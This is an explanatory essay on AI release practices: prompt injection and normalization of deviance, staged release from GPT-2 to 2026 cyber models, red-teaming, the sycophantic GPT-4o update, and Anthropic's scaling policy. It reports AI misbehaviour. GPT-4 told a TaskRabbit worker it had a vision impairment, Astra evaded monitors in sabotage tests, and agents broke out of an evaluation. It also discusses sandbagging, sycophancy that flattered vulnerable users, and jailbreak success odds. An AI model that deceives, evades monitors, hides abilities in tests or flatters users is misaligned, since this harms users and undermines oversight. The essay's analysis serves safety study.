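Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He wrote about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail. The model cannot reliably tell these instructions from its user's and may carry them out. The post, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, describes a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, above all in agents, which act on that output. Companies let a model take a consequential action, usually nothing goes wrong, and they come to check less or drop human approval altogether. Rehberger says that organisations confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*). Simon Willison, a programmer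 who writes about AI security, had been wondering whether anyone would care about the problem before an attack did real economic harm.

The comparison between NASA and AI companies is strongest where both treat past success as evidence of safety, and AI companies may have even less reason to do so than NASA had. The calculation for the shuttle assumed that each flight carried about the same risk, but an attacker waits until there is something worth stealing. A year without a successful attack may only mean that the product did not yet control anything valuable, so it is weak evidence of how safe the product will be once it has access to a company's bank account. For ordinary mistakes, AI companies have much better evidence than NASA had, because a product that people use millions of times a day quickly builds up a meaningful record.

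The deviance in Rehberger's case is less clear. NASA originally expected that hot gas would never touch the rings, and it had a written requirement for a working backup. Its own records showed how far the programme had moved from both. Developers of language models have known from the start that the models are unreliable, and many products never had a standard for how often an injected instruction might succeed. A company that ships such a product may be openly accepting a known risk, which could be reasonable where the harm is small and reversible, as with a bad summary of an e-mail. Vaughan's term fits better when a company starts with a rule, such as requiring a person to approve every payment, and then relaxes it because nobody has lost any money.

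Rehberger also had less evidence. Vaughan had thousands of pages of internal documents and sworn testimony, and could follow a single fault through years of reviews. Rehberger judged companies mainly by what their products do, which shows that they tolerate the weakness but not how they came to tolerate it. The companies' engineers can attack their own products every day at little cost, an advantage over Thiokol's engineers, who could not fire a full-size booster in freezing weather whenever they had a doubt. But the damage to the rings was visible when the boosters came back after each flight, while a successful prompt injection may go unnoticed.

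## Staged release, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-6 Astra in 2026

Every shuttle flight carried a crew, so NASA learned about the O-rings and the foam while lives were at stake. Software developers can start smaller, with a staged release, and use what happens at each step to decide whether to go further. OpenAI drew attention to the method in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text. By 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were using some form of it for their strongest models.

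### How the method works

A company can hold back a model's largest version, certain functions, access for most users, or the weights, which are the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. With hosted access, people send requests to the company's computers, and the company can log or refuse those requests or close accounts. The company can therefore stop further use of a hosted model, but it can't recall weights it has published.

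Between stages, the company is supposed to watch for malicious users and study possible harms. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that nobody has set a standard interval, and that serious research on social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

The company usually decides on the next step itself and picks the early testers, who may worry about losing access if they publish something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Testers could then speak more freely, but the board alone would not oblige the company to act on their findings.

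### GPT-2's four steps

GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), and the larger versions wrote more coherent text. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but published only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in e-mail or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI's report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), says the company delayed the larger versions so that it could learn from each size before publishing the next and give researchers and the public time to adapt.

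| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Announcement of all four sizes | No score reported |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, one of four partner institutions that got early access to the larger models or studied their output. In their first experiment, they gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article about North Korea, had it write continuations and picked the most readable ones. The methodological appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) records 125 people for each version of the story. Readers found the 355-million-parameter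 model's text credible about 66% of the time. The figure was around 75% for the two larger models, statistically similar to the real article.

Hand-picked samples show a model at its best, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study that used an automated filter instead of a person to choose the stories. This was closer to how a spammer would work, and it produced the scores in the table. Many readers noticed errors in the stories and explained them away. Plausibility mattered more to them than accuracy, which is why the larger models, although more accurate, were only slightly more credible.

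OpenAI wrote that the small increase in credibility score, from 6.72 to 6.91, made it more inclined to publish the largest model. It was comparing that model with the one it had already released, much as NASA had judged each eroded O-ring against the last. The bigger increase, from 6.07 to 6.72, had come at the previous step. A company that asks only whether the next model is much riskier than the current one can reach any level of risk by taking small enough steps. OpenAI had other reasons for going ahead in November, and readers already found the 774-million-parameter version about as credible as a newspaper, so the score had little room to rise. But OpenAI had not announced beforehand what score would have stopped the release.

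### Detecting the text

OpenAI also tested whether computers could detect GPT-2's writing. A simple classifier that counted words and pairs of words was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. Another language model, trained for the task, was right about 95% of the time for the largest. Detection was harder when GPT-2 had been retrained on a narrower kind of text, such as Amazon reviews.

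OpenAI did not consider 95% good enough for a detector to work alone, because its flags would often be wrong where machine-written text is rare. Half of the texts in OpenAI's test were machine-written, but suppose the share on a real forum is 1 in 100 and the detector is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds of text. Out of 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 posts by people, so only about 16% of the flagged posts would be fake.

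Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism found a more practical use for an imperfect detector. They retrained GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing, and it produced fairly consistent propaganda. They then tested a detector called GROVER, which missed most of the fakes but almost never labelled human writing as machine-generated. If such a detector flags even one or two per cent of an account's posts, an investigator has reason to look closer.

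Solaiman and colleagues found that detectors trained on a large model's text worked well on text from smaller models, while detectors trained on a small model's text did worse on text from larger ones. This is a problem for staged release, because defenders who could train only on the published small model would have been badly prepared for the next. OpenAI avoided this problem by publishing sample texts from all four sizes in May, months before it released the two largest models. The same difficulty presumably applies to other risks, since developers learn most about the model people are already using, but must then decide whether to release a stronger one.

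### Replication and the charge of publicity

Other people could build GPT-2 without OpenAI's help. Students at Brown University made a similar model and published it, partly to show it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, made a replica and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described the model and released the smaller versions.

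OpenAI's critics suspected that its caution was meant to attract attention. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) was still mocking the warning when the last GPT-2 model came out. OpenAI's own monitoring gives the critics some support. Its staff watched forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns, and saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, though this had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to media coverage of the announcement, so the warning seems to have drawn attention to the misuse it described. But OpenAI also negotiated legal agreements with outside researchers and published results that showed its detectors failing. That effort suggests the caution was more than a publicity stunt, even if OpenAI also enjoyed the coverage.

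The delay probably did little to keep GPT-2 from anyone determined to have it, but it produced the Cornell surveys, the detection work and a template agreement that other developers could use to share unreleased models. Leahy's change of mind suggests that the discussion influenced at least one person who could have ignored it. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse during the nine months, but this can't show that the delay prevented any, because the models already available weren't attracting much misuse either. OpenAI admitted that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. The last three months are the hardest to justify as protection, because others had released larger language models since August. OpenAI wrote that it kept to its schedule mainly to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

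### Access by user and function in 2026

The leading companies now stage access mostly by user and by function because of computer security. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a browser helps both the people who maintain the browser and those who want to attack it. The companies try to give defenders access first, so they can fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool.

| Model | First users | Next step | What the companies kept for selected users |
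|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | About 50 organisations, from 7 April | About 150 more, announced 2 June | The whole model |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Organisations in its Daybreak security programme, from 3 September | Paying users and developers, promised within days | The strongest cyber functions |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Some members of its Fairwind security programme, from 30 September | Paying users and developers, about two weeks later | A version without cyber guardrails |

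Anthropic was the most restrictive. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared Mythos Preview would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. The company set up Project Glasswing and gave access to its launch partners, which it said included Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. Access was by invitation only, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the organisations that joined in June also had to meet security requirements.

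Glasswing is also the programme with the most substantial published result. By Anthropic's own count in *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in important software by 22 May. People could no longer verify, disclose and patch flaws as fast as the model found them. This affects how long a head start needs to be, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed. The useful measure of progress is therefore the number of patches installed.

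Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the restricted launch "fear-based marketing", according to Machine Herald's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders* (2026), an article on a machine-written news site. OpenAI had faced the same charge over GPT-2. On 7 May, a month after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released its own cyber model only to vetted security teams. If the figure of ten thousand serious flaws is roughly right, the capability Anthropic restricted was real, whether or not the announcement helped sales.

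OpenAI divided access to Astra more finely. In August it had split Daybreak into two tiers, partly because defenders complained about how often AI models refused to help them, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). When Astra arrived, approved Daybreak customers could use it for common defensive tasks, according to Fortune (2026). A small group of "alpha testers" got the full cyber functions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) promised to extend advanced work later to Daybreak Blue, one of the two tiers, but gave no date and no public criterion for deciding when the testers had learned enough. Ordinary customers had only a short wait, though TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that many were frustrated and that Altman apologised.

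When OpenAI held back GPT-2, outsiders did not have the model file. Astra's cyber skills are present in the model that paying customers use, but it is trained to refuse requests to use them, with automatic classifiers as a second layer. This is a weaker boundary than withholding the file, because an attacker can keep trying to get past the refusals. OpenAI tested the refusals against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to talk a model out of its restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the classifiers, along with stricter refusals for accounts that OpenAI considers risky, should lower the odds.

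OpenAI also watches for a second danger, that Astra will take unauthorised actions without any malicious user. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop a task. Their usefulness depends on how much of the model's intentions appear in its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed when testers told it to evade the monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol, so it may need less monitoring, but the company is less able to monitor it while deciding what to release next.

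Google published the most explicit rules for choosing users. On 2 September, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the Fairwind Program, which gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power grids, and makers of widely used software. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Members may give access only to their own security staff and must track what those employees do. They may not share or resell access. They may analyse malware or run authorised attack simulations for defence or academic research.

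More than 650 organisations had joined, but only some of them got Argon, according to Diario TI's *Google reserva el primer acceso a Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reported that Google was still adjusting the guardrails using early testers' feedback and was taking part in a voluntary US government process for pre-release access to models. Google's main published security result was the discovery of a flaw that exposed personal information in software used by hospitals worldwide. Earlier frontier models had missed it. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw.

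Google opened Argon to paying customers around the world about two weeks after the launch, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Two weeks is long enough to find and correct faults in a refusal system, but it is very short for the hospitals and power companies Google wanted to protect, if Anthropic is right that patching is now the slow part. These organizations keep one advantage, because the version without cyber guardrails was meant only for the vetted defenders and Google's own teams.

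All three companies earn money from the customers they give access to, so they have a reason to keep widening it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI considers sales of defensive security a critical source of revenue. The first users are mostly customers, and so far the companies themselves have announced most of the results. GPT-2's partners were academic researchers, and outsiders learned more about the model's risks from their published work than they would have from a count of flaws.

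### What staged release cannot do

In 2022, Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted version before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. The leak cut short the planned interval, and the company could not withdraw copies people had already downloaded. Hosted access can also leak on a smaller scale if someone borrows or steals a login, so Google requires strong authentication.

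A head start also lasts only until somebody else offers the same capability without restrictions. OpenAI had a restricted cyber model a month after Anthropic, and a less careful rival could have released one to everyone. Unrestricted access is most likely to come from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the leading closed models by about three months on average. The estimate is a year old and covers general ability, so it may be wrong for hacking. In September 2026 Flynn, Google's vice-president for security, wrote that smaller open-weight models might struggle to fix complex vulnerabilities, but he was introducing a product that competes with them. If the gap in hacking is also a few months, organisations that joined Glasswing in June had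 until about the autumn to install their patches.

Staged release also starts too late for some dangers. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with Astra's abilities could cause harm during development if it acted outside its instructions. No customer was involved when OpenAI's agents broke out of their evaluation in July 2026. In one internal test, Astra found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an attack it had been assigned, before anyone outside the company had agreed to be an early user. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff may use it, which adds a step inside the company. But nobody can evaluate a model before it exists, so training still happens before the first step.

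## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts against good metrics

To decide whether a model is fit to release, a company can use automated tests, trials with a small share of customers, and people who try to make the model fail. In April 2025, OpenAI's checks gave conflicting results for an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The measurements looked good, but some experienced testers thought the model felt wrong. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it four days after the first users got it.

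### How a red-team review works

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company has outside experts attack its models. Staff first consider what could go wrong, who might be harmed and who might cause the harm, then choose whom to recruit accordingly. For the language model GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it looked more for people who understood misinformation and bias.

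The company then chooses which version to give testers. An early version without safeguards reveals the underlying risk, but it is awkward to use and the findings may be out of date by launch. A nearly finished version lets testers attack the safeguards, but leaves less time to change anything. Testing after release covers exactly what customers use, but only once they have started using it.

Testers also get instructions, which are loose if the company is looking for unknown risks and detailed if it has a particular threat in mind. They record each prompt and output, the type of problem, how serious they think it is and why. Staff compare these findings with the company's rules for its models. If no rule covers a finding, they have to write one or decide that the behaviour is acceptable. Engineers then change the model or the software around it, and testers try again.

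Developers turn some of testers' findings into automated tests. Red teamers found prompts that made DALL-E 3 produce sexual or misleading pictures, and OpenAI used GPT-4 to write many variations of those prompts to check later fixes. In tests of GPT-4o's speech, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, so OpenAI built a check for departures from the preset voice. These tests are easy to repeat on every new version, but they cover only faults that somebody has already thought of.

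The red team tests a model before release but does not decide whether to ship it. Ahmad and colleagues write that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and accountability for the risks it uncovers. Without a threshold, the company can release a model even after testers report a serious fault.

### The GPT-4 exercise

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company started recruiting testers in August, and more than 50 experts took part, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. They worked in rounds, attacking early versions and then versions with new safeguards.

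One tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature, finding suppliers and placing orders. The tester used this setup to find compounds for sale that were similar to a harmless leukaemia drug, then tried to buy one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home, and OpenAI could not establish why. Talking to the model alone would not have shown how well suppliers check their customers.

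The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and gather money and other resources. In one task, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC concluded that the versions it tried were ineffective at copying themselves. However, it could not retrain them for the task and never had the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need further experiments on the final model, and released GPT-4 before those experiments were done.

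The choice of testers also limited what they were likely to find. Most had a university education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought this probably steered testing towards risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. A footnote to the report mentions one such risk, sycophancy, a model's tendency to repeat back the answer a user prefers, which "can worsen with scale". OpenAI knew about this risk two years before the GPT-4o update, but did not include a test for it in its release decisions.

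### What happened in April 2025

OpenAI regularly adjusted GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness through further training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, had attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

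For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) of The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and picked the handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some of its users, giving each group a different version. A version known internally as HH won. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

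| Check before launch | Result for the April update | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests, which could block a launch | Among the best of the candidates | They looked mostly for harm by malicious users |
| A/B tests | Users preferred it and returned more often | They measured approval, which flattery can increase |
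| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some testers felt that something was off | OpenAI gave more weight to the measurements |

The two accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had an interest in remembering the warning as vague, while employees may remember it as clearer than it was. Even in OpenAI's version, though, the testers had noticed a real fault that did not show up in any of the measurements.

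OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was praising everything they wrote. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. The model also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce this behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

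OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, GG, from late March, was sycophantic too. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI had therefore measured HH against a baseline that already had the same fault. It did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

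The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH can't account for most of these cases, since it was in use for less than a week. GG and its successors were the default for much longer, until GPT-5 replaced them in August. A crisis during a conversation also doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. But the cases show why a model that agrees with everything is a safety problem as well as an annoyance.

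### Why the measurements won

The good results were less independent than they looked, because training had rewarded the model for answers that users liked and the A/B tests then measured whether users liked the model. A model that learns to flatter will do well on both. The A/B tests could not expose the error in the training signal because they shared it. The expert testers were judging by a different standard, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Their doubts were therefore more informative than another favourable metric would have been.

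Averages also hide harm to a small group. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a trial of 10,000 users, that share would be seven people. Even severe harm to all seven would barely change the average rating, and some of them might rate the model highly because it agreed with their delusions.

OpenAI's rules also gave the testers' view little force. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) states that OpenAI could release a model only if its score for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, was "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. The company had no equivalent written limit for personality. OpenAI recalled asking whether to hold back the update despite good results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". That wording makes launching the default and leaves the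 doubters to prove their case, as Roger Boisjoly had to before the Challenger launch.

The metrics were also close to what the business wanted. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, by April 2025 how often people came back had become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT. A higher return rate already counted as evidence that the product was useful, so a figure that should have raised suspicion looked like good news, without anyone having to decide that engagement mattered more than users' welfare.

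OpenAI had a reasonable case at the time for releasing the update despite testers' doubts. Testers who spend hours with every new model will often dislike something about it, and a company that stopped for every complaint would release very little. The value of such a warning depends on how often testers had said the same about updates that turned out well, which neither of OpenAI's accounts reports. But that uncertainty was a reason to investigate the complaint before dismissing it. OpenAI could have given the old and new versions a hundred bad business ideas and counted how many each one praised, which would have taken a few hours. Delaying a personality update by a few days would also have done little harm.

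### Giving a judgement the power to block

OpenAI changed its review rules in response. It promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (confident false statements) as possible reasons to stop a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect measurements or testers' opinions. Each launch would require explicit approval of the model's behaviour. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and publish known limitations with small updates as well as large ones.

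The commitment to act on testers' opinions was the most important change, because a sycophancy test will catch only sycophancy. But OpenAI did not say who would make the final decision, how many testers had to object, or what would happen if the decision-maker disagreed with them. Somebody needs the authority to block a launch based on testers' opinions, and preferably that person is not also responsible for usage targets. Delay also has to be the default, so that testers can stop a launch by describing what seems wrong, and the people who want to go ahead have to investigate and explain why it is acceptable. To keep such a rule from blocking every launch, a company could record each objection and later check whether it was right.

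The later evidence on OpenAI's behaviour is mixed. GPT-5 was less inclined to validate users, and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and announced a "Code Orange", according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its replacement cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Fortune). User ratings would presumably still have favoured the warmer model, so the pressure that got HH through review remained.

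### How much time testers get

Two press reports suggest that OpenAI's testing time was shrinking before the April update. In the first, published in July 2024 and reprinted by the Sun Journal, The Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed new checks for catastrophic risk into one week before GPT-4o's original launch that May, to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the newspaper's three anonymous sources said.

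A member of the testing team replied that a week had been enough, though he agreed that the timing was tight and said, "Let's not do it again". He also said that if the tests had found something alarming, OpenAI would have launched an earlier version that the team had already tested. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some audio and visual features for further safety work. The party invitation is weaker evidence than it sounds, since most employees expected the model to pass and companies plan launches in advance. A more serious problem was that OpenAI's internal safety advisers had to be ready to examine the results and recommend changes in a hurry. OpenAI published the full safety report on 8 August, nearly three months after the launch.

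The second report appeared in the Financial Times on 11 April 2025, less than two weeks before the GPT-4o update, and drew on accounts from eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test new models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester who called this "reckless". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two further complaints, that OpenAI had retrained only older, weaker models to see how dangerous they could become if misused, and that it sometimes tested unfinished versions instead of the ones it released. The company answered that the unfinished versions were nearly identical to the final ones and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of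 safety systems, said it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Both newspapers relied on anonymous sources, but OpenAI disputed what the short schedules meant more than the schedules themselves. The usual comparison of six months for GPT-4 with days for later models is still misleading. The six months included safety research and repeated changes to the model, and OpenAI said it also took that long to avoid speeding up a race between developers. The later figure is the time that some testers had. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to o3, its reasoning model of that spring, before release was more than two weeks, so others could still have had only days. Testing unfinished versions was not new either, since ARC had done so with GPT-4, and the final model differed from what it tested in ways that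 mattered.

The time a test needs depends on how long the fault takes to appear. Automation can shorten some tests, since a computer can try thousands of attacks overnight, but it can't speed up the effects of talking to a chatbot every day for a month. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of daily chatbot use with 981 people and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more, but a short trial could not have found the pattern. More time would not necessarily have prevented the April launch, however, because OpenAI's testers had noticed the problem before the company decided to launch.

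### What red-teaming cannot show

A red team can prove that a fault exists by producing it, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that no fault exists. Suppose fifty testers each try 1,000 prompts and get no harmful answers. Even if the prompts were a random sample of what users ask, the same arithmetic as for the shuttle's safe flights would rule out only failure rates above about 6 in 100,000. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the April update. If each asked one question a week, a failure rate just below that limit would still produce about 30,000 harmful answers a week. Red-team prompts are also not a random sample, because they are harsher than ordinary questions and cover only the dangers the testers had in mind.

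The company's instructions affect which dangers those are. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from a single sentence to several hundred words, with or without a definition of harm. They then had an AI model attack other models and found that changing only its instructions changed the success rate. Instructions with examples of harm tended to produce more successful attacks, while explicit definitions of harm were associated with fewer. The effect on human testers may be larger or smaller, but the researchers' broader conclusion, that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal, applies to them too. If a company publishes its results without its instructions, readers can't tell what the testers were looking for.

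The same difficulty affects the percentages companies report. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when the share of attacks that succeed is a valid measure of a system's safety. A lower share can mean a safer model, but it can also mean weaker attacks or a more lenient judge, and the judge is now often another AI model.

In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) attribute the obstacles mainly to the companies. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience. The interviewees described resistance and inertia in their organisations, and subtle harms to vulnerable users that nobody saw until after release. A sample this small, partly recruited through personal contacts, can't show how common these problems are. But the late discovery of harm to vulnerable users fits what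 happened with GPT-4o. Red teams usually imitate an attacker who wants something forbidden from the model, so they can miss the harm its praise may do to a lonely person who enjoys it.

Tests are also less reliable if a model can recognise them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines sandbagging as a model intentionally underperforming or hiding its abilities when it detects that someone is evaluating it. This would undermine capability elicitation, because a low score could mean either that the model lacks a dangerous skill or that it is hiding one. It could also make good behaviour in a test a poor guide to behaviour in use. More tests of the same kind would not help, since the model could recognise those too.

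Testers can make their tests look more like ordinary work, and can compare how a model behaves with and without signs of a test. OpenAI has also let some outside assessors read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because sandbagging may be visible only there. Assessors know to distrust a result if the reasoning mentions the test, but the model may have recognised the test without mentioning it.

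## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: limits written in advance, then revised

OpenAI's testers had no written limit to cite when they doubted the GPT-4o update. For the gravest risks, AI companies set limits in advance, in their safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the ARC team that tested GPT-4, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had a framework by December 2025, and eight of those companies had included conditions for halting development. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times and logged the changes, so outsiders can see how its limits changed as models approached them.

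### How a written limit works

In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), each limit started with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which existing safeguards would no longer be enough. The CBRN-3 threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

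To test for this, staff first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one they had fully examined. A model qualified if it had at least four times the "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated smaller improvements. Staff then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, or else treat it as though it had.

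When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to apply a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL, named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. CBRN-3 required ASL-3. Under ASL-3, the product had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the company had to protect the model's weights from thieves other than governments. Staff also had to check that the model didn't already need ASL-4. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic promised to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

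This procedure addresses two of the weaknesses in NASA's decisions before the Challenger accident. The shuttle programme judged each damaged O-ring against the last, so it came to accept more damage, whereas a threshold written years ahead stays the same unless somebody openly rewrites it. Under Anthropic's rule, doubt about a model also leads to stronger safeguards, while on the night before Challenger's launch doubt was treated as a reason to fly. The drawback is that the writers have to guess, because they are setting rules for models nobody has built, whereas biosafety levels apply to germs that exist. In 2023 Anthropic compared this work to "building the airplane while flying it".

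### The pledge of 2023 and its exceptions

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling, meaning work that makes models more capable, or to delay releases whenever its safeguards fell behind. The policy focused on catastrophes on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, describes the pledge to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

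In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it would not count other companies' language models as part of the normal background when it measured the danger its own model added. If rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do the same. The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), described the pledge as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels".

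| Version | What Anthropic promised if safeguards were not ready | What it wrote about less careful rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause scaling or delay deployment | It might loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
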